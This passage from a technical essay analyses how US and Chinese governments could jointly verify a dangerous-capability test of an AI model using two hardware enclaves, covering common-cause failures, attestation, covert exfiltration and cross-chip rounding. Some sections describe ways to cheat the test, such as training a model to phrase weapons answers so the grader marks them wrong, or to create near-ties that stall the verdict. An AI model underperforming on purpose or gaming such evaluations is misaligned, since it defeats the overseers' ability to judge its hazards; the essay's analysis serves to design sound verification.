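A backup built differently from the main component can protect against design flaws that an exact copy would share. The first Ariane 5 rocket, lost less than a minute into its flight in June 1996, carried two identical guidance units running the same software, one active and one on standby. The official inquiry found that both had tried to store a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity that was too large for 16 bits. The software came from Ariane 4, whose flight path had kept the value small enough. The backup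 shut down first, and the active unit failed in the same way a fraction of a second later.

Boeing guarded against a different kind of shared fault in the 777. Each of the airliner's three primary flight computers contains three processors, from Intel, Motorola and AMD, with a different compiler for each. A flaw in one processor or compiler should affect only one of the three processors in each computer. But all three run software compiled from the same source code, so a mistake in that code could affect the whole system. If two different enclaves run the same evaluation program, a mistake in it could likewise affect both.

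Ethereum comes closest to Chen and Avizienis's original idea. Separate teams write the programs, called clients, that check each new block of transactions, and validators, who run the clients, vote on which blocks are valid. In February 2025 developers activated the Pectra upgrade on Holesky, a test network. The upgrade required clients to know the address of the contract that receives validators' deposits, which differs between Ethereum networks. Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025) reports that three of the five teams whose clients process transactions had not set the correct address for Holesky.

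When a validator made a deposit, three faulty Ethereum clients (Geth, Nethermind and Besu) split from the other two, Erigon and Reth. *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, a post-mortem by Sigma Prime, which writes another part of Ethereum's software, explains that the faulty clients had accepted an invalid block. More than two-thirds of the network was running one of the faulty clients, so the vote endorsed the invalid block. Three days later, only about 10 per cent of the validators' stake supported the valid chain, according to Galaxy. *Majority Fork Protection Through Distributed Validator Technology* reports that the recovery took about three weeks.

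The teams had not copied one another's code. ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* reports that the upgrade's specification gave the deposit address for Ethereum's main network but not for its test networks, that Besu's software used the main network's address when no other was supplied, and that no procedure existed for comparing different clients' settings. Geth's developers acknowledge in the Ethereum Foundation's *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they hadn't set an address for Holesky. According to EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident*, some clients used an address of all zeros. The clients reached the same wrong verdict even though their incorrect settings differed.

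A two-of-two rule would have helped in some cases. Of the ten possible pairs of the five clients, three would have agreed on the wrong answer, six would have disagreed, and only Erigon and Reth would have agreed on the right one.

The same thing could happen in the AI test. Suppose the specification doesn't say how long the model's responses may be. The American software cuts them off at 200 words by default and the Chinese software at 300, but the model usually works through a problem for 500 words before giving its answer. Both programs would mark most responses wrong. The model would score below the threshold on both machines, so the governments would receive matching "pass" results that were meaningless.

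Besu's developers recommend that software stop early if a setting is missing, rather than rely on a default. They also want the client teams to share one set of configuration values. That would create another shared component, but the clients need to agree on those values anyway, and it's easier to check one published list than five hidden ones.

### Putting a number on the pair

A common-cause failure is one fault or event that makes several supposedly independent components fail together. Reliability engineers often estimate its effect by assuming that a fixed share of each component's failures have common causes and that the rest are independent. In the American company's test, an enclave fails if it gives a false result, whether by accident or because someone has compromised it.

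Take the illustrative failure probability of 0.1 for each enclave, and suppose that a fifth of failures come from common causes:

- Common causes make both enclaves fail with probability 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02.
- Each enclave fails for reasons of its own with probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- Both fail for separate reasons with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064.
- Both therefore fail with probability 0.02 + 0.0064 = 0.0264, or about 0.026.

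If the enclaves failed independently, the probability of both failing would be 0.01, and the pair would be ten times safer than a single enclave against a false verdict. With common causes included, the pair is still about four times safer. Common causes account for three-quarters of the remaining risk.

Other assumptions give these results:

| Share of failures from common causes | Joint failure if each enclave fails with probability 0.1 | Joint failure if each enclave fails with probability 0.01 |
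|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 5 per cent | 0.014 | 0.0006 |
| 10 per cent | 0.018 | 0.0011 |
| 20 per cent | 0.026 | 0.0021 |
| 50 per cent | 0.053 | 0.0050 |
| All | 0.1 | 0.01 |

Common causes matter more as the enclaves become more reliable. If common causes account for 20 per cent of each enclave's failures, the joint failure probability is 2.6 times the independent figure when each enclave fails one time in ten, but about 21 times when each fails one time in a hundred. This explains why Knight and Leveson's results were so far from independence even though most failures were not shared. In an average pair, less than 2 per cent of one program's failures coincided with the other's, but the programs were so reliable that chance would account for almost none of these joint failures.

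The 20 per cent is only an assumption. Four of the seven AMD flaws discussed earlier also affect Hygon processors, so the share for AMD and Hygon could be higher, but those flaws are not a random sample. Nobody can estimate the share for Intel and Huawei from published attacks, because outsiders have not tested Huawei's accelerator enclave.

Running the pair for a few years wouldn't establish the joint failure probability either. If the two governments completed 20 tests without a joint failure, the probability could still be as high as 0.14 at 95 per cent confidence. They would need about 300 clean tests to show that it was below 0.01, and they would have to know the right result each time. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software that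 must almost never fail, and they consider the other arguments for independence too weak to replace experiments. The calculation is better for comparing designs than for estimating a government's actual risk.

### An attacker who chooses the flaw

Every probability so far treats failures as random. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs 8 and 20 failed together on 323 inputs in a million, so a random input had about one chance in 3,000 of making both fail. An attacker who knew one of those inputs could make both fail every time. Against an attacker, whether a shared flaw exists and whether the attacker can find it matter more than how often it causes failures by chance.

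A capable attacker would also look for shared flaws first, because breaking two unrelated enclaves takes two successful research projects, while exploiting a flaw in a common part may take only one. The 20 per cent share in the calculation describes failures when nobody is deliberately targeting particular parts. A state that concentrated its engineers on the common parts could raise the joint failure figure well above 0.02 without getting any better at attacking the rest.

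A similar failure occurred on Sepolia, another Ethereum test network, nine days after the Holesky failure. Its deposit contract produced an extra message that Geth and other clients couldn't interpret. Beiko (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra Incident Update*, reports that many clients stopped including transactions in blocks. Developers first triggered the flaw by accident when they sent a deposit to test the upgrade. According to van der Wijden (2025), in *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, someone then triggered it again on purpose, using a case the developers had missed. Once someone had found a transaction that triggered the flaw, it no longer mattered how rarely ordinary users would have sent one.

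Deliberate differences help more against an attacker than against chance. In the example with hard and easy inputs, two programs written by the same method fail together on a random input with probability 0.0325. If an attacker picks a hard input, this rises to 0.55 × 0.55, or about 0.30. With one program of each method, the attacker's best input gives 0.55 × 0.05, or about 0.028. The attacker gains much less by choosing the input because no type of input is hard for both methods.

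That calculation applies to an attacker who knows which inputs are hard in general but has not seen the actual programs. A government that can test copies of both enclaves in private may find an input on which both fail, if there is one. The American and Chinese governments would probably have these copies, since each would have to inspect the other's machine before trusting the scheme with its secrets.

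If a government already controls one enclave through its maker, its chance of compromising both is its chance of breaking the other. Parts that both enclaves share can raise that chance, because a weakness the government knows about in the first may also exist in the second.

### One evaluation program or two

The largest component the enclaves share is the evaluation program, which the two governments would put there themselves. It loads the weights, gives the model the questions, marks the answers and produces the verdict. If it contains a mistake, both enclaves will repeat it and still correctly attest that they ran the agreed program.

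The company could exploit this without attacking any hardware. Suppose the marking code recognises "B" as an answer but not "Option B". The company's engineers, who must read the code before they let it handle the weights, train the model to write "Option B" whenever a question concerns weapons. The model then answers the hazardous questions correctly, but the code marks its answers wrong and both enclaves return "pass".

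A flaw in the code that loads the weights could be worse, because the company supplies the weights file and both enclaves must open it. If a malformed file can take control of the loading program, the company could use the same file to take over both enclaves, read China's questions and set both verdicts. China could try something similar with the file of questions, perhaps to obtain the weights.

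A small chance of such a flaw outweighs most of the benefit of unrelated hardware. If the two enclaves really were independent, with a joint failure probability of 0.01, and the company had a 0.05 chance of finding a usable flaw in the common program, the total chance of a false verdict would be

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0595

or nearly six times higher.

An American team could write the program for the American enclave, and a Chinese team could separately write a version for the Chinese one. A trick would then have to work on both versions. The teams could also run both on public models and practice questions beforehand, and investigate every disagreement. Writing two versions would be far cheaper than it once was. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have sharply reduced the cost of writing programs and that people have begun experimenting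 with many versions of a program from the same specification. The teams would need to avoid using the same language model, which might introduce the same mistakes into both versions.

But two versions would still share a specification and any gaps in it. Separate teams also find it hard to stay independent. Boeing planned to have different teams write the 777's flight software, but its engineers reported that the teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence, and Boeing settled on one version. A longer specification would reduce the questions, but it would also push both teams towards the same design, as Knight and Leveson thought had happened at UCLA.

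Two versions would also disagree more often when neither was at fault. In the trial before Knight and Leveson's, programs that did the same calculation in a different order produced slightly different numbers, which made correct versions look faulty. Knight and Leveson therefore required the students in their 1986 experiment to use a common function for comparing numbers.

Writing the program twice doesn't make leaks less likely either, and each side would need to review two programs instead of one.

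The alternative is for both sides to review a single program as thoroughly as they can. They would have less code to read than with two programs, and reproducible builds would let both governments confirm that the enclaves were running the code they had read. Reviewers with opposite interests might also notice different things. But each side has a reason to keep quiet about some of what it finds. If American reviewers discovered that the marking code ignored "Option B", they could say nothing and exploit it. Only the Chinese review would then protect China from that flaw, so even with two governments reading the program, each kind of mistake may have only one honest reviewer.

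The two sides should probably write only part of the program separately. Most of the code consists of the libraries that run the model, which are far too large to write twice for one test, though the American and Chinese chips will need partly different versions of them anyway. The code that opens the two secret files, marks the answers and issues the verdict can be much smaller, so each side could write its own version and review both. Knight and Leveson expected practical systems to have separately written versions of only their most critical functions, and their students' programs were mostly a few hundred lines long. Both versions would still follow the same specification, so the two governments should agree on every setting in writing, and neither program should start if a setting is missing.

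## Running the same test in both without exposing the model

Once the two sides have agreed on a program, they must run it on both machines without showing the company the questions or letting Beijing keep the weights. Audits of AI models currently rely on contracts or manual processes, according to *Attestable Audits* (2025), and neither government could easily enforce a contract against the other. Nobody appears to have published a full procedure for a US-Chinese pair. The procedure below combines standard practice for commercial enclaves with proposals for monitoring AI data centres.

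### The procedure

1. Both sides read the program's source code, and each compiles it separately. They check that their compiled files are identical and record the measurement that each enclave should report.
2. The company encrypts its weights and publishes a hash of the unencrypted file. China does the same with its questions and marking key.
3. The two sides jointly choose a seed, a number that determines any random choices the model makes.
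4. Both enclaves start the program. Neither has received any secrets yet.
5. Each side sends each enclave a new random number. The enclave replies with an attestation containing that number, its measurement, its firmware version and a public key it has just created.
6. Each side checks both attestations against an agreed list. If everything is correct, the company sends both enclaves the key to the weights, and China sends both the key to the questions. The sender encrypts each key so that only the intended enclave can open it.
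7. Each enclave decrypts the two files, checks them against the published hashes and runs the test.
8. Each enclave signs a statement giving its verdict, the hashes of the source code, weights and questions, the settings, and a number identifying the run. At first it releases only a hash of this statement.
9. Once both hashes are out, the enclaves release the statements. The verdict stands if they agree.

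Steps 2 and 8 use a hash as a commitment, which fixes a file without revealing it. After step 2, the company can't substitute a weaker model if it learns what the questions are about, and China can't replace its questions with ones chosen to make this model fail. The enclave adds a long random number to the verdict before hashing it, and reveals that number in step 9. Without the random number, anyone could hash both possible verdicts and see which one matched.

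Step 3 is needed because language models usually choose each word partly at random, based on a seed. If the company knew the seed beforehand, it could try many slightly different versions of its model and submit whichever scored lowest. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) uses "coin-flip" protocols to give two rivals random numbers that neither controls. In a typical version, each side commits to a secret number, both reveal them, and the sum becomes the seed. The side that reveals second learns the sum first and could refuse to continue, so the agreement should limit how often either side may refuse.

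Step 6 follows commercial practice. NVIDIA's requirements for confidential AI systems allow a model's key to be released only after the attestation has matched the policy and included a fresh random number from the verifier. The system must stop if anything fails to match. Gloria Z explains that weights arriving before this check would sit for a time in a machine whose state nobody outside had confirmed.

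Each attestation mainly convinces the side that trusts the chip's maker. Hygon's attestation shows the company that a Hygon key signed the right measurement. That would reveal an honest mistake, such as loading last month's version, but not a forgery Hygon had helped make.

### One source, two measurements

The two measurements will differ even when both enclaves run the same program. A compiler produces different instructions for an Intel processor and for the Arm cores in Huawei's accelerator, so the compiled files have different hashes. Intel and Hygon processors can run the same compiled file, but they hash different startup components and use different hash functions.

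A verifier therefore has to compare each measurement with a separate reference value. The two governments could sign a list containing a hash of the source code, hashes of the compilers and libraries, and the expected measurement for each enclave. Each side builds both versions itself, so it can confirm that both reference values come from the same source. If the two sides write their marking code separately, the list would contain hashes of two sources.

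Gloria Z warns that fully reproducible builds are still unusual. Many developers instead rely on a trusted service, such as GitHub Actions, to compile the program and vouch for the result. But GitHub belongs to Microsoft, so this would require Beijing to trust an American company again. Each side would also need a working copy of the other's compiler.

The measurement has to cover the settings as well as the code. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclave system, it heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of weaknesses. Options passed to a program when it starts can change what it does without changing its hash. In the AI test, one such option could be the limit on the length of the model's answers. Tinfoil, a company that sells private AI services, includes a commitment to its configuration file in the startup command, which the hardware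 measures. The first program to run then enforces that configuration.

### Two certificate chains and two sets of ciphers

To check both attestations, each side needs the root certificates of every maker involved. Officials could exchange these in person when they sign the agreement, so nobody can substitute false ones later.

Some attestation systems also depend on the hardware maker during the check. Intel's first scheme for SGX required the verifier to use an Intel service, according to *Attestation Mechanisms for Trusted Execution Environments Demystified* (Ménétrey, Göttel and colleagues, 2022). A later scheme lets verifiers run the service themselves. China would want a scheme like the later one, because otherwise an American company could see when China's verifiers were working and refuse to answer them.

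The cryptography differs too. China's national standards include SM2 for signatures and key exchange, SM3 for hashing, and SM4 for encryption. American products use counterparts such as ECDSA, SHA-2 and AES. Software can support both sets, so compatibility is a smaller problem than trust. Each government may suspect that the other knows of a weakness in the standards that the other promotes.

For the commitments in step 2, the two sides can publish a SHA-2 hash and an SM3 hash of each file. Anyone who wanted to swap a file later would need a replacement that matched both hashes, so each side could rely on the function it trusted. Secrecy, however, depends on both functions, because a weakness in either might reveal something about the file. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it reduces that risk.

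The chips are harder to change. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that hardware must be replaced when the cryptography built into it becomes obsolete. If mathematicians broke SM3, the two sides could quickly change how they hashed their files, but any enclave with SM3 fixed in its silicon would produce unreliable measurements until its maker sold a new chip.

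A second root of trust can make a forged attestation harder to produce. On Hygon's CSV, the separate TPM chip that CNCF describes provides one as follows:

1. The TPM creates a signing key that never leaves the chip, and an independent certificate authority certifies it.
2. Each new confidential virtual machine contains a virtual TPM, a program that measures what starts. It requests a certificate for its own key, which the physical TPM and the authority issue together.
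3. The virtual TPM signs a report of its measurements. A verifier follows the certificates back to the authority and can check Hygon's own attestation alongside.

If the verifier requires both reports, someone with Hygon's root key could no longer forge the evidence alone. However, the virtual TPM still runs on the Hygon processor, so a corrupt processor could feed it false measurements. Its certificate request also passes through the hypervisor, which the host controls. The verifier should therefore check that both reports contain the same public key and the same random number. Otherwise, a host could combine a genuine Hygon report from one virtual machine with a genuine TPM report from another.

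### How an honest run can go wrong

The agreed list of firmware may go out of date between the agreement and the test. Gloria Z argues that once a maker has found and patched a flaw, verifiers should immediately treat machines with the old firmware as insecure. If nobody updates the list, both enclaves will pass the check while running firmware that outsiders may know how to break. If engineers update a machine but not the list, the check will fail and the test won't start. The two sides could freeze the firmware a few weeks before the test and look for newly published flaws on the day.

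The random number in step 5 prevents a host from reusing an attestation from an earlier, clean start. The host could still run a second virtual machine beside the attested one, but the public key ensures that only the attested enclave can decrypt the keys sent in step 6. An enclave also creates a new key pair each time it starts, so the host can't restart the enclave with the old keys and repeat the test until the host gets the result it wants.

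Two enclaves can also disagree because they received different inputs. The system prompt, the order of the questions and the seed all affect the answers, so each enclave should hash them with the questions. The weights need particular care. Gloria Z describes two hashing mistakes that could give different models the same hash:

- A developer who wants to hide the model's architecture might hash the weights without recording how they fit together. The same numbers arranged in different layers would then match.
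- The program might check the hash before it compresses the weights to save memory. The check would then miss any change made during compression.

The hash should cover the architecture and the table that converts text into tokens. If the program compresses the weights, it should hash them again afterwards. Even with identical inputs, the two chips may round their arithmetic differently, so the two sides have to agree on how to handle this before the test.

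Finally, a match would prove very little if one enclave had copied the other's answer. Brazil would see two matching statements and think that two machines had done the calculation when only one had. Copying would also help the cheat described earlier, who tries to break into the Chinese enclave and falsifies the American answer only if the break-in works. If the American enclave could read the Chinese answer first, the cheat could check whether a false answer would match. Steps 8 and 9 make the American enclave commit to its answer before it can read the Chinese one, so the cheat has to risk a mismatch.

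### Letting the weights into a Chinese machine

The procedure so far protects the weights from everyone except the maker of the Chinese enclave and anyone who can break into it. That is often enough for a commercial customer, but the American company has to assume that Beijing can read whatever enters a Chinese chip, so it also needs to stop the machine from sending that data out.

Cankaya's layout is designed to run the same test on American and Chinese hardware without exposing the model. The machines, which might fill only three racks, would stand in a guarded, air-gapped room inside the company's own data centre. Simple optical components that both sides can inspect would control how data moves between the machines. Glass fibre would separate the two sides' electronics, which is why the layout is nicknamed the "Glass Perimeter". The layout exists only as a draft design, although many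 of its parts are on sale.

China's messages enter through a one-way link. The sending end has a laser but no light sensor, and the receiving end has a sensor but no laser, so the Chinese machine can't send anything back along the same cable. An optical isolator between them lets light through in only one direction. The company also taps the fibre on both sides of the isolator to check for light travelling the wrong way.

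A splitter then sends identical copies of the incoming light to each machine. The simplest type is a set of fibres with their glass cores fused together, which an inspector can check under a microscope. This prevents anyone from secretly giving the machines different inputs, but a malformed input file could still take over the program that opens it. Cankaya also leaves open who should supply the device that produces the signal for the splitter.

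A fast AI accelerator is too complex for even its own government to verify fully. Cankaya therefore gives each side a small, trusted checker, perhaps built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. The checker sends work to the accelerator and examines the results. In Cankaya's main use for it, the checker tests whether the output the company declared for a past calculation is correct. It withholds the declared output from the accelerator, which can then match it only by doing the calculation.

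TrustGuard, an academic system that Cankaya cites, is a precedent for part of this design. It uses a small "sentry" to repeat the arithmetic of an untrusted processor, and blocks any output that it can't confirm. Its prototype needed only 3,543 lines of hardware description, few enough for formal verification to be practical.

The AI test has no declared output to withhold. The checker could hide the marking key and the other machine's result, but a corrupt accelerator could produce a false pass without either, by returning bad answers whenever a question mentioned a pathogen. If China used NVIDIA accelerators under a Chinese checker to gain speed, the accelerators on both sides could follow that rule without communicating, and their wrong answers would match.

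China should therefore use its own accelerator or repeat some of the work on slower hardware that it trusts. If an accelerator falsified a share p of the answers, repeating k randomly chosen ones would expose it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

If the accelerator gave 100 false answers out of 1,000, China would have a 96 per cent chance of catching it by repeating 30 of the 1,000. Just 10 false answers might be enough to change the result if the model scored near the pass mark. Repeating 30 would then catch the accelerator only about a quarter of the time, and China would have to repeat about 300 to reach 95 per cent.

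Nothing leaves the room until the machines' results match, and an optical splitter on the Chinese machine's output lets the company see what that machine is sending. But light can carry hidden signals in its wavelength, polarisation or timing as well as in the agreed message. A forwarding device controlled by the company therefore converts the light into an electrical signal and resends the message with a new laser, at a time the company chooses.

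Now China has to worry that the company's device will change a "fail" to a "pass". A second splitter sends a copy of the outgoing message back to the Chinese machine, which can check it against the original. If the two differ, the machine still has to warn Beijing over a cable the company controls. Cankaya lists designing a secure alarm channel as an open problem.

The signature in step 8 could also leak information. An SM2 or ECDSA signature uses a secret random number, and anyone who has the signing key can work that number out from the signature. A rigged Hygon chip could use the decryption key for the weights as its "random" number. Beijing would then receive an ordinary-looking signature containing 256 bits of stolen information. Cankaya and colleagues raise a similar concern about encryption keys that one side can choose freely.

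A method that the computer scientist Leslie Lamport published in 1979 would solve both problems for a pass-or-fail result. Before receiving the weights, each enclave would choose two long random numbers, one meaning "pass" and the other "fail". It would put their hashes in its attestation, along with the hashes of the weights and questions. After the test, it would reveal only the number for its verdict. The company couldn't change that verdict, because it wouldn't know the other number. The revealed number also couldn't contain anything about the weights, because the enclave would have committed to it before they arrived. The company could still block the message, and a rigged enclave could still leak one bit by deliberately causing a mismatch.

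The Chinese machine might also send data out by radio, by sound or through its power cable. Cankaya considers radio and power lines the most serious routes, and recommends jamming radio signals and filtering the power lines. Blocking every hidden channel is probably impossible. For ordinary data centres, he thinks keeping these channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than eliminating them.

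At 1,000 bits a second, secrets of different sizes would take very different times to leak:

| Secret | Approximate size | Time to leak |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 terabyte | 250 years |
| 1,000 questions | 500 kilobytes | A little over an hour |
| Decryption key for the weights | 256 bits | A quarter of a second |

A leaked key is the greatest danger to the company, because if Beijing already had a copy of the encrypted weights, it would need only those 256 bits to read them all. This is a strong reason for Cankaya's rule that confidential data must not leave the building even when encrypted. By these figures, China's questions are also easier to steal than the American weights. The machine most likely to leak the questions is an American one in an American building, so China would need its own sensors in the room.

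After the test, the Chinese machine may still have the weights in its memory. Cankaya proposes filling all its memory with random data and then asking for randomly chosen pieces of that data. A machine that still held the weights wouldn't have room for all of it. It couldn't fetch the missing pieces from a disk unnoticed, because ordinary memory responds in about 100 nanoseconds and even the fastest drives take several microseconds. Wiping the working memory of a group of servers this way would take tens of minutes, and wiping their drives would take hours.

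This works only if the company knows how much storage the machine has. A rigged machine could have undeclared memory, and storage chips normally contain spare capacity. The company might reasonably insist on destroying the Chinese machine's storage or never letting that storage leave. China could demand the same for the American machine, which has held China's questions.

### Encryption alone, or a divided model

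The room adds considerable expense, and the company might ask whether it could rely on encryption instead or avoid giving China the complete model.

| | Enclave encryption alone | Cankaya's layout | Model divided between the machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Beijing needs to steal the weights | Control of the Chinese enclave and a way to send data out | The same, but past shielding, guards and output checks | The American machine's part as well |
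| Two full results to compare | Yes | Yes | No |
| Main drawback | The maker can defeat it | Hidden channels and an unfinished design | Weak or very slow checking |
| Current state | Commercial products | Draft design | No tested system for this purpose |

Encryption alone would be enough for the trial with public weights suggested earlier. If the weights are secret, encryption is still worth using inside the guarded room because it protects them from cleaners, technicians and third countries.

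Splitting the weights into secret shares would protect them better, but computing with the shares is very slow. Dividing the model by layer would be simpler. The American machine would run the whole model and commit to the numbers passing between its layers. China would then choose a tenth of the layers at random, receive only the weights for those layers, and repeat that part of the calculation.

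But the fewer layers the company reveals, the less assurance China has. A cheat could falsify the answers by tampering with a single layer, and China would have only a one in ten chance of having chosen that layer to check. To be certain of catching the cheat, China would have to receive every layer. Repeating the test with new layers would improve detection but expose more of the model at the same rate. A 10 per cent chance of being caught might deter a company that expected heavy penalties, but it is a weak basis for accepting that a model is safe.

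Another possibility is to reverse who controls the enclosure. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes three confidential ways to repeat a calculation. In one, which resembles Cankaya's layout, the checking side's machine works inside an enclosure controlled by the evaluated side. In another, the evaluated side's machine works inside an enclosure controlled by the checking side, so the weights stay on American hardware. That suits the paper's purpose of checking outputs that the monitors have already recorded, because a machine that calculated wrongly would fail to reproduce them. A new test has no recorded output to compare against, so China would again have to trust the score an American machine produced.

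The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, which Cankaya keeps as a second plan in case the technology matures. One system he cites, zkLLM, took 803 seconds on one GPU to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. If each question and answer fitted within that length, proving all 1,000 would take about nine days on one GPU, or a little over two hours on a hundred. A leading model would take longer, but proving one test is far more practical than proving everything a data centre does.

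The weights would never leave the company's machines, and China wouldn't need to trust any American hardware. But the company would have to read the questions to produce the proof, so China could use each set only once. These proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the proof would cover a slightly altered copy of the model.

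## Making the arithmetic agree across different chips

Rounding also causes a problem for the two-enclave test. Two untampered machines can run the same weights on the same question and produce different answers, because they add the same numbers in different orders and so round them differently. If the two sides accepted only identical answers, they would then reject a valid test. They could allow small differences, but a cheat could hide tampering within that allowance, so it matters how far engineers can remove the differences.

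### How the order of a sum changes its result

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed count of binary digits and a scale. The common 32-bit version keeps 24 digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216 (2 to the power of 24), but just above that only the even ones. Suppose a chip has to add 16,777,216, 1 and 1:

(16,777,216 + 1) + 1 = 16,777,216

16,777,216 + (1 + 1) = 16,777,218

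In the first case, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,217, which this format can't represent, so the chip rounds it back to 16,777,216. The same thing happens when it adds the other 1. In the second case, the chip adds the two ones first, then adds 2 to the large number and gets 16,777,218, which the format can represent. Both results follow the standard rounding rules.

AI models often use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps only eight significant binary digits, so 256 + 1 comes out as 256. Chips usually keep the running total of a long sum in 32 bits, then round it to BF16 when they store it.

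A language model's computation consists largely of such sums, many with thousands of terms. Adding the terms one at a time would be too slow, so a chip splits each sum into parts, adds up many parts at once and combines the results. The order in which it does these additions is called the reduction order.

### Where two chips differ

The lowest level is built into the chip. NVIDIA's GPUs do most of a model's arithmetic in tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers and add up the products. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes how the A100's tensor cores add eight products at a time to a running total. They align all of these numbers to the largest, cut off any digits outside a 26-bit window, and add what remains. No software setting can change that order. Other generations of tensor core group and round the products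 differently, and Huawei's Ascend uses a matrix unit that Huawei designed itself.

Exponentials are another source of differences. A model computes them whenever it weighs one word against another. The international standard for floating point, IEEE 754, fixes the result of addition and multiplication to the last bit but leaves chipmakers free to approximate exponentials. NVIDIA's chips use lookup tables that vary by generation. Cankaya found that their results were off by up to two units in the last binary digit.

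Software chooses how to divide the work on a chip. A GPU kernel is a small program for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library contains many kernels for matrix multiplication and picks one according to the chip and the shape of the matrices. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) ran seven matrix multiplications through cuBLAS on three NVIDIA GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100, using 32-bit arithmetic and identical inputs. None of the seven produced the same bits on all three GPUs. When two GPUs gave different results, 88 to 99 per cent of the numbers differed, though by less than five millionths of the output's scale.

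A software update can have the same effect. When Cankaya updated CUDA, NVIDIA's programming toolkit, from version 11.8 to 12.1 on an A100, the model's internal values changed by 1 to 5 per cent.

A model's answer can also depend on how many other requests arrive at the same time. Servers process requests together in batches to use the chip efficiently, and the batch size changes the shape of the matrices, which may change the kernel. The content of the other requests made no difference in any of Cankaya's experiments.

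A large model also needs several chips. If the chips split each sum between them, the split points depend on the number of chips, so eight American GPUs and 32 smaller Chinese cards would round differently. Giving each chip whole layers avoids this, because each chip then finishes its own sums and passes only the results to the next. Cankaya split a model by layers across one, two and four A100s and got identical results.

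### Random differences and repeatable ones

All these differences are repeatable, because the same chip, software and batch size give the same bits every time. Cankaya confirmed this with ten runs on each of seven NVIDIA products. Separate cards of the same model also gave matching results, so small manufacturing differences did not cause the mismatches.

True randomness comes from atomic additions, in which each of several parts of a chip adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. If the results are 16,777,216, 1 and 1, the total depends on the order in which the parts finish. Cooper and colleagues ran matrix multiplications that used atomic additions 50 times each, for six matrix shapes on three GPUs. In 15 of the 18 combinations, they got 50 different results.

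Popular software for running models now rarely uses atomic additions. Cankaya found them only in certain kernels that unpack weights stored as small whole numbers. Qwen 3 8B gave varying results with one such kernel and identical results with a different unpacking kernel.

Before the test, engineers can run the same practice questions twice on each machine to separate random differences from consistent differences between the machines. If one machine's two runs give different results, the cause is random, and engineers need to remove it before a comparison with the other machine can be very informative.

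Some mismatches have causes other than reduction order. In *EigenAI*, Alves, Stephens and colleagues (2026) traced one inconsistency to faulty memory and dealt with it by switching on error correction. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard prompt for Llama 3.2 includes the current date, so test runs that continued past midnight used slightly different prompts. Up to 37.6 per cent of problems then seemed to diverge between GPUs, but the results matched once the researchers held the date constant. Two enclaves with their clocks set to Washington and Beijing time would have different dates for about half of every day.

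### From a rounding error to a different answer

At each step a language model scores every possible next token, and in the simplest setting the program picks the one with the highest score. Rounding can change that choice only when the top two scores are nearly tied. Cooper and colleagues measured the gap at 2.6 million positions in the output of three small models. They expressed it in nats, as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. The typical gap was between 4 and 19 nats, and at 4 nats the top token is about 55 times as likely as the runner-up. But at about 1 per cent of positions the gap was under 0.1 nats, which makes the top token at most 11 per cent likelier.

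A single changed token can redirect the rest of the answer, because the model chooses each token based on the ones before it. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again in changing batches. The two answers to a request often matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference, most pairs had almost no further stretch in common.

Cooper and colleagues give a formula for how often this happens. If p is the chance that rounding changes any one token, an answer of L tokens changes with probability

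1 − (1 − p)^L

where p is half the chance that the gap is smaller than the shift caused by rounding. The half is there because a shift that widens the gap does no harm. For small gaps, the chance of a gap below x nats is roughly 0.1x. With BF16 arithmetic, changing from one type of GPU to another typically shifted the gap by 0.063 nats. That makes p about 0.003, and an answer of 500 tokens would change with probability 0.79. In the American company's test, nearly 800 of the 1,000 answers would differ somewhere. The formula is rough, but the measured figures were similar: between 31 and 100 per cent of problems diverged, depending on the model and the benchmark.

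Many of those answers would reach the same conclusion in different words, but some would reach a different conclusion. Yuan and colleagues tested models in 2025 under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Cooper and colleagues report that accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students, varied by up to 9 per cent, and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens. The competition has only 30 problems a year, so three changed answers would be enough to move the score that far. A test of 1,000 questions should give a steadier score, but a model close to the pass mark could still pass on one machine and fail on the other.

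Rounding differences also give cheats an excuse. A company that expected to fail could train its model to score two answers almost equally, so that even untampered machines disagreed and the evaluation gave no verdict. Someone who had tampered with an enclave could make it leak stolen information through its choices between nearly tied words, then blame the hardware for the mismatch. Releasing only "pass" or "fail" prevents most of this leakage. Exact arithmetic would remove the excuse in both cases.

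### Making one kind of chip repeat itself

Most work on the problem aims to make one type of GPU give the same answer every time. In 2025 Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, published kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, a property called batch invariance. Cankaya says this reduces throughput by about 20 per cent, while Cooper and colleagues say the 20 per cent slowdown applies to matrix multiplication alone.

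Gond and colleagues measured larger losses. On an H100, one of these kernels reached 194 trillion operations a second, compared with 527 trillion for cuBLAS. SGLang, a widely used program for serving models, lost between 24 and 36 per cent of its throughput in deterministic mode. When only one of 11 simultaneous requests needed a repeatable answer, all 11 had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

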